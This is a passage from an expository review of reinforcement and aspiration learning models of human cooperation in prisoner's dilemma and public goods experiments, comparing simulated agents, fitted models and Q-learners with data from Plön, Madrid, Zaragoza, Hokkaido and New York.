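These numbers also explain the apparent moods. When more of an agent's neighbours cooperate, its payoff is higher, which reinforces whatever it just did. It therefore becomes more cooperative if it had cooperated and less cooperative if it had defected. The agent learns only from its own payoff, but an observer who compared its choices with its neighbours' would see moody conditional cooperation.

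Defecting always yields a payoff of at least 1, which is above this aspiration level, so every defection lowers p. The decline still ends because, as p falls, the drop after a defection shrinks in proportion to p, while the rise after a rewarding cooperation grows in proportion to 1 − p.

### A decline at roughly the human pace

Ezaki and colleagues put 100 such agents on a 10×10 grid and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. The agents started at p = 0.5, and in each round they had a 20 percent chance of doing the opposite of what they intended. Cooperation dropped within about 20 rounds and then stayed level.

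We can calculate this decline by hand if we treat every agent and every neighbourhood as average. Cooperation then falls from 50 percent in the first round to 46 in the second, about 40 in the fourth and about 31 in the tenth, and settles near 25. Each round, the gap between cooperation and this plateau shrinks to about 0.85 times its previous size. The factor was 0.43 in the illustrative fixed rule, and a decline lasting 25 rounds would have needed about 0.88. Learning therefore produces the slow change that a fixed moody rule does not, at least with β = 0.2.

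The agents' individual behaviour is also close to the Plön data. After cooperating, an agent near the plateau (p = 0.08) cooperates again 24 percent of the time if none of its neighbours cooperated and 50 percent if all of them did. After defecting, it cooperates 24 and 21 percent of the time, respectively. The lines fitted to the Plön students rise from 20 to 55 percent after cooperation and fall from 22 to 14 percent after defection. The Plön payoffs were the same except that the temptation payoff was 4 instead of 5.

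Ezaki and colleagues found much the same pattern on a random network with four neighbours per agent and in groups of five where everyone played everyone, so it does not depend on the grid. They also adapted the model to a public goods game with the same group size and multiplier as the one in the 16 cities. Agents in this game choose how much to contribute instead of whether to cooperate, so the researchers added a threshold above which a contribution counts as cooperation. The agents were clearly conditional cooperators when the threshold was 30 or 40 percent of their money, but only weakly so when it was 50 percent.

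### The starting level and the floor

Ezaki and colleagues attribute the early drop to the relatively high starting probability, which they set to 0.5. The model does not explain why agents, or people, begin there, a gap it shares with the fixed rules. It also does not explain why the second fixed game in Madrid began at 32 percent. Agents that kept their learned p would begin that game at the plateau, and agents that reset p would begin it at 50 percent.

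The plateau is partly an assumption as well. With a 20 percent chance of executing the wrong action, an agent that always intends to defect still cooperates in a fifth of all rounds. Actual cooperation is 0.2 + 0.6p, which cannot fall below 20 percent. Ezaki and colleagues report that their results were largely unchanged when they varied the error rate and the number of rounds. That can hold for the general pattern, but hardly for the exact height of the plateau. The averaged calculation, with β = 0.2 and A = 0.5 as before, gives:

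| Chance of executing the wrong action | Lowest possible cooperation | Plateau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | about 5% |
| 10% | 10% | about 12% |
| 20% | 20% | about 25% |

At these settings, most of the cooperation on the plateau comes from errors, much as it came from random choices in the imitation model of the Plön experiment. Ezaki and colleagues use an average over the first 25 rounds for most of their comparisons, which partly hides the role of errors because it includes the early rounds, when cooperation is still high.

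A 20 percent error rate is within reason for people. In Plön, defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation about a quarter of the time. But if the error rate represents that kind of exploration, the researchers built the plateau into the model rather than getting it from learning.

The floor also makes it very unlikely that an agent never cooperates, so these learners don't reproduce the constant defectors in Madrid, and neither did identical rule-following agents. Ezaki and colleagues represent such players by adding agents that always intend to defect. The learners' moody pattern hardly changed when these added agents made up as much as half of the population. The researcher chooses how many to add, as with the mixed population in the Madrid simulations.

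A later version of the model, in Ezaki and Masuda's *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (2017), has a much lower floor. Its agents started at p = 0.8 with an error rate of only 5 percent, so 77 percent cooperated in the first round. The 100 agents sat on a ring with two neighbours each and played 50 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 1 per neighbour and gave that neighbour either 2 or 6.

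With a benefit of 2 and an aspiration level of 1, cooperation in the averaged calculation falls below 40 percent by the tenth round and settles at about 35 percent, far above the minimum. It stays above the minimum because mutual defection in this game gives agents a payoff of 0, less than they aspire to, so agents surrounded by defectors keep trying cooperation.

Ezaki and Masuda wanted to explain when fixed neighbours increase cooperation. With a benefit of 6 and two neighbours, their agents cooperated more with fixed neighbours than with shuffled ones, as the Yale students did in the experiment by Rand and colleagues. This difference shrank as the number of neighbours grew, and there was little difference with a benefit of 2. So learners can respond to the payoffs of a new game as people did, but agents with a fixed moody rule cannot.

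### Two models that need opposite aspirations

However, the low-error version also loses the match to the human pattern of individual choices. Ezaki and colleagues found in 2016 that their agents reproduced this pattern only when A was between 0 and 1 and β was not too small. In that game, this range places the aspiration level between the payoff for being exploited and the payoff for mutual defection. Such an agent gets more than its aspiration level from mutual defection, so it tends to keep defecting when others defect. Its behaviour resembles a noisy version of Grim, the strategy of permanent retaliation, although a noisy Grim strategy without learning did not produce the moody pattern.

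With higher aspirations, mutual defection pays less than agents aspire to, so they switch away from it. This resembles the Pavlov strategy, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. At A = 2, agents with no cooperating neighbours were more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, the reverse of what people did in Madrid and Zaragoza. Very low aspirations also fail to reproduce human behaviour. At A = −1 every payoff is satisfactory, so agents hardly react to their neighbours.

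But cooperation also dropped within about 20 rounds and then levelled off when the aspiration level A was 1.5, which is outside the range for the moody pattern. The group curve is therefore easier to match than the moody pattern, and matching the curve alone does not show that an agent has a human-like aspiration level. In Ezaki and Masuda's low-error runs, the aspiration level was also above the payoff for mutual defection.

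The Spanish experiments pose a further difficulty. In Madrid and Zaragoza, being exploited and mutual defection both paid 0, so no aspiration level lies between the two payoffs. Perhaps a level just above 0 would work, since agents would then be only slightly dissatisfied among defectors. But Ezaki and colleagues' 2016 simulations of the prisoner's dilemma don't show whether it would, because being exploited paid less than mutual defection in them.

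The other main learning model needs the higher aspirations. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, obtained their best results with the aspiration level A halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. They call an aspiration level below the payoff for mutual defection questionable, because a player would then be satisfied with the outcome the whole group would like to avoid. Ezaki and colleagues reply that Grim-like learners cannot be exploited by players who always defect, while Pavlov-like learners cooperate with them every other round.

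### Learning the moody rule itself

Cimini and Sánchez's agents follow the moody rule from the start and adjust its three parameters, q, r and p. The chance that an agent cooperates after defecting is q. Its chance of cooperating again after cooperating depends on r and p, where p is the strength of its response to neighbours. Each of the 1,000 agents began with random values, and half of them cooperated in the first round. The simulations covered a grid, a network with a few highly connected agents, and a population whose links changed after every round.

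The researchers then let the parameters change under seven rules. Five were forms of imitation, in which an agent copies all three parameters from a neighbour. The other two were aspiration learning and best response, which moves an agent's parameters a small step towards whatever would have earned the most against its neighbours' last choices.

| How parameters change | Cooperation in the long run |
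| --- | --- |
| Copying successful neighbours (four rules) | depends on the network, often zero |
| Copying a random neighbour | stays near its starting level |
| Best response | zero on every network |
| Learning, fixed aspiration level | about 30% on every network |
| Learning, adapting aspiration level | about 20% on every network |

When players imitated others, usually only one set of parameters survived, and it varied from run to run. Players who learned from their own payoffs ended up with parameters clustered around the same values regardless of the starting distribution, and Cimini and Sánchez consider those values compatible with the lines fitted to people's choices in Madrid and Zaragoza. The network made no difference to these learners because they ignore their neighbours' payoffs.

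In the version with adapting aspirations, each agent moves its aspiration level a fifth of the way towards its latest payoff after every round, so agents with low payoffs end up with low aspirations. On average, aspirations stayed between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Cimini and Sánchez take this as support for choosing an intermediate level in the version with fixed aspirations.

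Adding agents that always defect lowered cooperation from 30 percent to 25 percent when they made up a fifth of the population, and to 20 percent when they made up two-fifths. The learners' parameters did not change. The supplement to *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* also reports simulations that combine learning with best response. When learning was the larger component, cooperation settled between the levels that the two rules produce separately.

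Cooperation falls to 30 percent because the agents' parameters change as they learn. The average agent starts with q = 1/2 and p = r = 1/3. By the averaged equation for fixed rules, a population with those values would, without learning, stay at its initial cooperation rate of exactly 50 percent. The model has no errors of execution that could keep the plateau higher.

The simulations don't predict how fast cooperation falls. Cimini and Sánchez plot them over 10,000 rounds, so the 25 rounds in which cooperation declined in Madrid would take up a quarter of one percent of the horizontal axis. They report that the learning rate, which scales every change in the parameters, affects only how fast the population settles, unless it is so high that the parameters never settle. The predicted level of cooperation therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of learning rate, but the timing does.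 Cimini and Sánchez did not estimate the learning rate from the human data, so one could pick it afterwards to match a decline of 25 rounds or of 250.

Their result on individual behaviour is less impressive than it looks because, as Ezaki and colleagues object, every agent follows a moody rule by design. The same critics point out that p and r always receive the same kind of update and end up equal. An agent is then exactly twice as likely to cooperate again when all its neighbours cooperated as when none did. Lines fitted to people's choices give ratios of about 2.8 in Plön, 2.6 among the responsive players in Madrid and 1.3 on the Zaragoza grid. Doubling is a reasonable middle value, but the algorithm imposes it rather than letting the agents learn it.

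### The same learners in pairs

Human pairs who stay together behave quite differently from groups, so they are a useful second test. Michael Macy and Andreas Flache (2002) simulated such pairs with an early aspiration model, which *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated. The simulation used the Plön payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) and an aspiration level of 2, so mutual cooperation and exploiting the partner are satisfactory, while mutual defection and being exploited are not.

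Suppose both players currently cooperate with probability p. The model divides the gap between payoff and aspiration by its largest possible value, 2, so the stimulus is 0.5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting, −0.5 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Apart from the learning rate, the changes in one player's p are:

- mutual cooperation, with probability p²: up by (1 − p)/2;
- either player exploits the other, with probability 2p(1 − p): down by p;
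- mutual defection, with probability (1 − p)²: up by (1 − p)/2.

These changes cancel out on average when (1 − p)² = 3p², which gives p = 0.37. Players who start at p = 0.5 therefore tend to drift down to 0.37, so cooperation declines modestly at first and then levels off.

The plateau eventually ends when both players happen to cooperate several times in a row, because each success makes the next more likely, until they cooperate almost always. How long this takes depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, nearly all simulated pairs were cooperating almost all the time after 512 rounds, whereas at a rate of 1/16, pairs were still clustered around 37 percent cooperation after more than two million rounds.

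Fast learners in this model thus go through roughly the same stages as the pairs in Madrid, where cooperation dipped for about 20 rounds and then rose above 80 percent. But the recovery needs long unbroken runs of mutual cooperation, and Izquierdo and colleagues found that even rare mistakes interrupt them. The agents that matched the grid curve made mistakes in 20 percent of rounds, which limits their cooperation to 80 percent, so the settings that work for a grid cannot reproduce the Madrid pairs.

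Simpler learning models have the opposite problem in pairs. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reports that models that ignore reciprocation predict that cooperation will decrease over time, whereas human pairs often learn to cooperate. It describes an experiment by Danieli in which groups of four people played 300 rounds in pairs. In the last 50 rounds, 65 percent of choices were cooperative when partners stayed the same, compared with 15 percent when the four players swapped partners at random after every round. The simple models predicted behavior much better when partners changed.

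Erev and Roth proposed a remedy in 2001. In Izquierdo and colleagues' summary, earlier models failed because their agents could learn only which action to take next. People may instead learn which strategy to follow over many rounds, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. That would explain why learning raises cooperation among fixed partners and lowers it among changing ones. If so, an agent that learns only a probability of cooperating may succeed on grids because retaliation there is too poorly targeted to matter much.

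### Evidence that people react to payoffs

On a grid, a player's payoff depends only on the player's own choice and the number of cooperating neighbours. A player who learns from payoffs can therefore look identical to one who responds directly to neighbours' choices. Adding random noise to the payoffs makes it possible to tell them apart, because players still see what their neighbours did but earn more or less than those choices would normally bring.

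Bereby-Meyer and Roth ran such an experiment in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*. Noisy payoffs slowed the decline in cooperation among people who met a new opponent each time, and made it harder for people in repeated games to learn to cooperate. Both effects fit the older finding that people learn more slowly when an action's result is partly random, and a rule based only on others' choices would predict neither.

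Aspiration learning predicts a slower decline in cooperation under noise. In the worked example, a defector earned 3 and its probability of cooperating, p, fell from 0.50 to 0.27. If chance adds or subtracts 5, the defector earns either 8 or −2, and p becomes 0.05 or 0.73, which averages 0.39. The same noise leaves the cooperator's p at 0.54 on average instead of 0.60. The gap between the two actions narrows from 33 points to 15, so cooperation falls more slowly. This tests only the direction of the effect, and several other learning rules would pass the test. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) later tested aspiration learning against people's choices.

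## Learning models fitted to human choices

Ezaki and colleagues showed that aspiration learning produces an early decline and a plateau in cooperation for some settings. This kind of result is the easiest to obtain because the researcher is free to choose the settings. Fitting a model is harder because the researcher must find the settings that bring it closest to a particular set of human data. But a model with four or five adjustable numbers can usually match a smooth curve that falls and levels off, since such a curve has only about three features: where it starts, how fast it falls and where it ends. The hardest test is to predict a curve that was not used to choose the settings.

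A paper's title is a poor guide to whether it predicts new choices or fits a model to choices already observed. For instance, *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2016) reports that a theory in which people judge actions by how they turned out in similar past situations fits the cooperation observed in an earlier experiment.

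How much human data a model receives while predicting also matters. If researchers give it everyone's real choices up to round 9 and have it predict only round 10, its mistakes cannot build up. If people repeat their last choice 85 percent of the time, a model that always predicts a repeat is right 85 percent of the time. But if simulated players follow that model, nobody switches and cooperation stays at its starting level. To test whether a model reproduces the timing of the decline and the later plateau, researchers have to let it run on its own from the first round.

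### Adding social norms to experience-weighted attraction

Aspiration learners learn only from the payoff they received. In experience-weighted attraction, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, players also learn from what the other action would have earned. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* uses a simplified version that gives received and forgone payoffs equal weight. Each agent has a drive to cooperate, D, which changes after every round:

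D(t+1) = (1 − α)D(t) + ΔU(t).

Here ΔU is how much better cooperating was than defecting in that round, and α is the share of the old drive that the agent forgets. The probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where β sets how strongly the drive, D, affects behaviour. An agent with a drive of zero cooperates half the time.

With the Zaragoza payoffs, defecting earned 3 more than cooperating against a cooperator and the same against a defector. If a share c of the neighbours cooperated, the money part of ΔU is therefore −3c per neighbour. To this the researchers added h times the pull of a social norm in favour of cooperating:

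(2s − 1) + w_O c + w_I s c,

where s is 1 if the agent itself has just cooperated and 0 if it has defected. The first term strengthens the drive after cooperation and weakens it after defection. The second strengthens it when more neighbours cooperate, and the third adds to this response only in agents who have just cooperated. The moody pattern is thus an assumption of the model, as it was for Cimini and Sánchez.

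The researchers then replaced the 625 pupils on the grid with a single representative agent. They assumed that learning is slow compared with the switching of individual choices, and that every neighbourhood looks like the population average. The agent's probability of cooperating, x, then follows

x(t+1) = x^(1−α) / [x^(1−α) + (1 − x)^(1−α) · e^(−βΔU(x))],

with ΔU(x) = −3x + h(2x − 1 + w_O x + w_I x²).

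### How closely the model follows Zaragoza

The researchers fitted the model's settings to the same Zaragoza data that the model is meant to explain. They used the cooperation rate in each round, the straight lines describing how pupils responded to their neighbours, and the average cooperation rate over the last ten rounds (30.6 percent on the grid and 35.5 percent on the irregular network). They also fitted the starting level, at 58 and 53 percent respectively, so the model does not explain why cooperation begins high.

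The paper reports close agreement on both networks, with cooperation falling from about 60 to about 35 percent, but it shows this only in graphs and gives no numerical measure of error. The first row below uses the published estimates for the grid in the equation. The second row removes the norm (h = 0) and uses values chosen here for illustration, α = 0.2 and β = 0.118.

| Single agent | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | Settles at |
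| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With norms, fitted to the grid | 58% | 54% | 50% | 47% | 42% | 37% | 35% |
| Without norms | 58% | 51% | 47% | 43% | 39% | 36% | 35% |

The fitted agent completes more than nine-tenths of its decline within ten rounds. This is slower than the fixed moody rule, which reaches its plateau after about three rounds with the Zaragoza figures, because the agent carries 56 percent of its drive over from one round to the next. It then stays at 35 percent and does not reproduce the slow second phase of the pupils' decline. The start of the curve is also a weak test, because the researchers allowed three times the usual error in the first two rounds. They did not expect their approximation to capture the fast initial drop.

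The table also shows that a purely selfish learner can nearly reproduce the group curve, so the curve is little evidence for norms. The selfish learner still cooperates 35 percent of the time because forgetting keeps moving its drive back towards zero, where it would cooperate in half of all rounds.

Individual choices are better evidence. Without the norm terms, the agent would respond to its neighbours in the same way whether it had just cooperated or defected, but the pupils' responses differed depending on what they had just done. With the norm terms, the agent's chances of cooperating are within about five percentage points of the lines fitted to the pupils' choices. However, the term that separates cooperators from defectors only makes agents more likely to repeat their last choice, and habit would do the same. The fit also cannot show how much norms matter compared with money, because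 the data determine h only in combination with β.

The researchers fitted the model to each network separately instead of using the settings from the grid to predict the irregular network. Their estimates of α were 0.44 and 0.26, although the two human curves were almost identical.

A single agent also leaves out the wide differences between the pupils, because it has only one propensity to cooperate. Without other agents, the model can't show clusters or differences in earnings. Its equation has no random term, so its plateau is perfectly flat and has no fluctuations to compare with those of the human group.

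The paper also claims that the two groups were near a critical point, where a small change in conditions would cause a large change in cooperation. Its evidence is that the fitted settings are 3 and 11 percent away from such a point in the model. This inference depends on the model being right, and the experimenters did not change the conditions to see how strongly the pupils would react. The paper calls the evidence preliminary.

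### Learning rules against conditional rules in Japan

Horita and colleagues compared several models by fitting them to individual choices. They had 200 students at Hokkaido University play in groups of four, 100 with fixed partners and 100 with partners who changed every round. Everyone played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gave up 15 of 25 yen, and each of the other three received 10 yen. Cooperation declined in both conditions, but, unlike in Plön, it was consistently higher with fixed partners.

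The team tested two rules that use only the previous round. One depends on what the others did, and the moody version also depends on the player's own choice. They compared these with aspiration learning and with Roth–Erev learning, in which players keep a score for each action based on the payoffs it has brought. Their main measure was the Akaike information criterion, where lower values are better. It falls when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people actually made, and rises with each adjustable parameter. The percentages below convert the same results into the geometric average of the probabilities each model gave to the students' actual choices. Tossing a coin would score 50 percent.

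| Model | Criterion, fixed groups | Probability, fixed groups | Criterion, shuffled groups | Probability, shuffled groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 53% | 2,279 | 55% |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 59% | 1,869 | 61% |
| Aspiration learning | 1,901 | 61% | 1,522 | 67% |
| Roth–Erev learning | 1,899 | 61% | 1,611 | 66% |

The learning models did best in both conditions, but only slightly better than the moody rule when partners were fixed. In the public goods game, the moody rule did best with fixed partners and the learning models did best with shuffled ones.

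Memory may account for much of this lead. The moody rule makes the same prediction for everyone in the same situation, even for a student who has defected 15 times in a row. A learning model builds up a separate propensity for each student, so it can capture lasting differences between people even if they don't come from learning. This would also explain why the lead was largest with shuffled partners, where students in the prisoner's dilemma did not respond to what others had done.

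The fitted aspiration level was below 10 yen, the least a player could earn in a round, so in the model every outcome made players more likely to repeat their last choice. This also suggests something closer to habit than to the learning in the earlier simulations. The Hokkaido students did not show the usual moody pattern. With fixed partners, they cooperated more when others had cooperated, even when they had just defected themselves.

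*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* objects that pooling the choices from all rounds may discard information about how cooperation changed over time. This is partly right. The learning models process each student's rounds in order, but a single score for 1,900 choices does not show when the errors occurred. A model that is wrong mainly in the early rounds can score as well as one that is wrong mainly in the late rounds. Each prediction also starts from the student's real history, so a good score does not show that a group of such agents playing one another would reduce their cooperation at the same rate as humans. Horita and colleagues did simulate the fitted learners, but to check how they responded to others' cooperation, and the agents passed that test.

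### Predicting games left out of training

In a much harder test, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016, *Predicting Human Cooperation*) combined 168,386 choices from eight earlier studies in which people played in pairs. The data covered 30 versions of the game, which differed in payoffs, length and other rules. The researchers trained their model on 29 versions, simulated play in the remaining one from its rules alone, and repeated this until they had predicted all 30.

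Their model consists of two logistic regressions, which are formulas that turn a weighted sum of factors into a probability. One predicts the first choice from the rules of the game. The other predicts each later choice from the rules, both players' previous choices and the round number. Simulated players do not adjust to their payoffs, so this is not a learning model like the others here. Any tendency for cooperation to fall over the rounds is a fixed part of the formula.

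Nay and Vorobeychik compared this full model with each of its halves, with a version of experience-weighted attraction that adjusts its own settings as play goes on, and with the average cooperation rate in the training games:

| Model | Root mean squared error, each round | Correlation, each round | Root mean squared error, average of each game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.149 | 0.755 | 0.126 |
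| First-choice formula only | 0.154 | 0.709 | 0.113 |
| Later-choice formula only | 0.163 | 0.713 | 0.136 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 0.213 | 0.241 | 0.194 |
| Average of training games | 0.224 | −0.697 | 0.203 |

The most informative comparison is with the first-choice formula, which uses neither the round number nor any earlier choices and so predicts a flat line for each game. Its error was only half a percentage point larger than the full model's, a difference that was not statistically significant, and it predicted average levels slightly better. Its correlation can be high because the calculation combines all 30 games, so a model can score well by predicting which games produce more cooperation, even if it captures none of the changes within them.

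Correlations within single games show that the full model captured many of the changes. They were 0.8 or higher in 20 of the 30 games and negative in four. Two of the perfect correlations mean little, however, because those games lasted only two rounds, and two series of two points always correlate perfectly if both rise or both fall.

Experience-weighted attraction did only slightly better than the average of the training games. Nay and Vorobeychik attribute this largely to the first round, since the model takes account of payoffs but not of features such as how long the game is likely to last. A poor start matters because people tend to repeat their earlier choices. In simulations of a typical game, 18 percent of later choices were cooperative when the researchers forced all players to defect in the first round, compared with 68 percent when they forced all players to cooperate. The single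 agent fitted to Zaragoza avoided this problem because its starting level came from the data.

The same tendency explains why the full model predicted 86 percent of individual choices after the first round when given the real previous choices, but was typically off by 15 percentage points when it simulated a whole game. The forecasts cover at most eight rounds, so they can test whether a model predicts the start of a decline in a new game, but not whether it predicts a plateau after 20 or 25 rounds.

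### Predictions for new players and a new game in Madrid

Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, used the same collection of experiments but held out sequences of choices instead of whole games. They trained algorithms on 8,000 sequences by rewarding them for matching the human choice, then tested them on 257 others. In the test sequences, human cooperation fell from about 70 to 40 percent. Two simple bandit algorithms, which track how well each action has done and ignore the situation, followed this decline. Q-learning and related methods learned to defect almost all the time.

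Two other algorithms had low errors even though they learned nothing and chose at random throughout. Lin and colleagues noticed from the curves that the algorithms' constant cooperation rate of 50 percent happened to be close to the human average. The team also suggests that people may ignore the situation when they play, since the bandit algorithms did best. This is doubtful, because Nay and Vorobeychik found that the other player's last move was the second most useful predictor of later choices in the same collection.

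Other researchers have used models that do learn from payoffs to predict how cooperation between pairs of people changes over time. For example, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, simulated whole sessions without using any choices from them. The closest equivalent for people on a grid is *Predicting human cooperation* by Alvarez-Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), which fitted a model to the first fixed game in the Madrid data and tested it on the second.

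One study used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a random walk between two barriers, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The first barrier the walk reaches determines the player's choice, and the time it takes to get there is the response time. The direction of the walk depends on the previous round and on how many rounds the player has spent with the current neighbours.

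In every round of the second game, the model explained more than 75 percent of the variation in the distribution of response times. The cooperation rate follows from that distribution, but the figure doesn't measure how well the model predicted the rate. The test was also easier than predicting the responses of a new group, because the same 169 students played both games and the model received their real choices from the previous round before each prediction.

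The round number produces much of the decline by itself. With the barriers 5 units apart, no initial bias, and equal weight on the player's own payoff and others' payoffs, cooperation under the published settings falls from 39 percent at the start to 25 percent by round 47. The count restarts when the neighbours change, which builds a recovery like the one in Madrid into the model.

Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues also let a simulated player run freely for 58 rounds among seven others who cooperated with a fixed probability. Its cooperation fell to a level similar to people's, however often the others cooperated. But it cooperated slightly more when the others cooperated less, which is the reverse of conditional cooperation.

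## Learning algorithms and people in indefinitely repeated two-player games

Q-learning lets a computer program find profitable behaviour by trial and error. Economists study it because algorithms now make strategic decisions such as setting prices, not because it resembles human thinking. To compare it with people, they mostly use two-player games that continue after each round with a fixed probability, since researchers have tested people in many versions of these games. Over successive matches, human cooperation can fall, rise or stay level, depending on the payoffs and the continuation probability.

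### What people learn from one match to the next

Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 matches each, with a new random partner every time. After each round, the match continued with probability 1/2 or 3/4. A player earned 50 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48 cents. The two continuation probabilities and three cooperation payoffs made six versions of the game, and each student played only one.

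| Continuation probability | Mutual cooperation pays | Trust needed to cooperate | First-round cooperation, first match | First-round cooperation, all matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 32 | cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

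In the first match, the continuation probability made little consistent difference. Most of its effect came with experience.

The third column shows how likely the partner must be to play Grim for playing Grim to be worthwhile. Embrey and colleagues used the same measure of strategic uncertainty for games of known length. With a continuation probability of 3/4, a match lasts four rounds on average. If mutual cooperation pays 40 cents, playing Grim against a Grim partner earns 4 × 40 = 160 cents, and always defecting earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Against a constant defector, Grim earns 12 + 3 × 25 = 87, and always defecting earns 100. Playing Grim therefore gains 35 cents or loses 13 compared with always defecting, so it is worthwhile if the partner plays Grim with a probability of at least 13/(13 + 35), or 27 percent. With a continuation probability of 1/2, the gain shrinks to 5 cents, the loss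 stays at 13, and the required probability rises to 72 percent.

Grim is risk-dominant if this probability is at most one half, so that Grim is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. In terms of the continuation probability δ, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The sucker's payoff S appears here but not in the equilibrium condition for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), because that condition assumes the players already trust each other.

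Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 percent in matches that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5 percent after 110 rounds. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31 to 22 percent. Where it was also risk-dominant, the rate rose from 47 to 71 percent, although it ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions of this kind.

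How cooperation changes over a session also depends on how far δ is from the risk-dominance threshold. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder combined 161 sessions from 17 papers, with 2,612 people and 232,298 choices. First-round cooperation fell over a session when δ was below the threshold, rose when δ exceeded it by more than 0.15, and stayed at around 50 percent in between.

### A model in which people learn only how to begin

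Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder could predict most of this with a model in which experience changes only the first choice of each match. If Δ is the distance from the risk-dominance threshold, a player starts by cooperating with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(α + βΔ + e))).

The player's experience e begins at zero. After each match, λ times the total payoff from that match is added to e if the match began with cooperation and subtracted if it began with defection. Payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. The estimates are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182.

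Learning in this model is fast. With Δ = 0, a player has a 43 percent chance of cooperating at the start of the first match. Five rounds of mutual cooperation raise that chance to 66 percent for the next match. If the player instead exploits the partner once and both then defect for four rounds, the chance drops to 31 percent (for a gain from exploitation of 2 on the rescaled payoffs).

After the first round, simulated players follow a fixed rule. They cooperate 99.5 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, 1.2 percent after mutual defection, and 35.5 percent after a round in which only one of them cooperated. The corresponding human figures were 97, 5 and about 32 percent.

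The researchers tested the model on sessions they had left out when estimating it. Its typical error in predicting a session's average cooperation was 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for a straight line based on Δ and 23 for the same prediction for every session. The best machine-learning method did about as well as the model. When the researchers left out whole groups of treatments with similar Δ, the model's error rose only to 13 points, while the error of the best machine-learning method rose to 15.

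Letting players also learn how to respond later in a match did not improve the predictions, possibly because they have little to gain from it. In simulations, learning about the first choice captured about nine-tenths of the extra payoff from learning in every situation.

The fitted rule also implies a small early decline within each match. If half the players cooperate at first, cooperation falls from 50 percent to 43, 40, 39 and 38 percent over the next four rounds and then barely changes. It falls because pairs in which only one player cooperates end up in mutual defection more often than in mutual cooperation. As with the fixed rules on the grids, the decline happens without any learning.

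The same rule would not reproduce human cooperation in a long match. Over hundreds of rounds, its cooperation rate drifts towards 43 percent wherever it starts, whereas the pairs who played about 100 rounds in Madrid passed 80 percent. People there went back to cooperating a little less than half the time after defecting, far more often than the 5 percent found after mutual defection in these shorter matches. In half of the sessions in the combined data, matches averaged 6.7 rounds or less, which leaves little time for cooperation to recover.

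Identical learners in this model can also end up behaving very differently, because some happen to meet cooperative partners early. A player who always defects in the later matches may therefore have started out like everyone else. Chance can also make whole groups diverge. For the version with δ = 1/2 and a reward of 48, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 groups of 14 players. After 10,000 matches, the middle 90 percent of groups ranged from 0 to 79 percent cooperation. An algorithm's final level in such a game could therefore differ greatly from that of one human group and still be well within the range for people.

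### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. With one round of memory there are four situations: both players cooperated, both defected, only the agent cooperated, or only the partner did. The agent therefore keeps eight numbers. After each round, it updates the one for the situation it was in and the action it took:

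new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[payoff + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the situation after the round, and the last term is the value of the best action in s′. Unlike an aspiration learner, the agent takes into account what its action makes possible later.

For example, let α = 0.15, δ = 0.9 and the reward for mutual cooperation be 40. Defecting for ever against a defector is worth 25/(1 − 0.9) = 250. Suppose the agent values cooperation after mutual defection at 260, so it cooperates. If the partner defects, the agent earns 12, and if the best action in the new situation is worth 250, the estimate becomes

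0.85 × 260 + 0.15 × (12 + 0.9 × 250) = 256.6.

After four such failures, the estimate is below 250 and the agent goes back to defecting. If the partner had also cooperated, and the best action after mutual cooperation were worth 300, the estimate would have risen to 267.5.

Learning agents sometimes explore, meaning they choose an action at random, because an agent that always took the action that looked best might never discover a better one. In some studies the exploration rate is constant, while in others it starts near 100 percent and shrinks towards zero.

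### People cooperated more in all twelve games

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared people and Q-learners in twelve versions of the game, with the same payoffs as in the New York experiment and continuation probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95. They used data from earlier experiments for eight versions and recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam for the other four. Each recruit played up to 15 matches, with a new partner each time.

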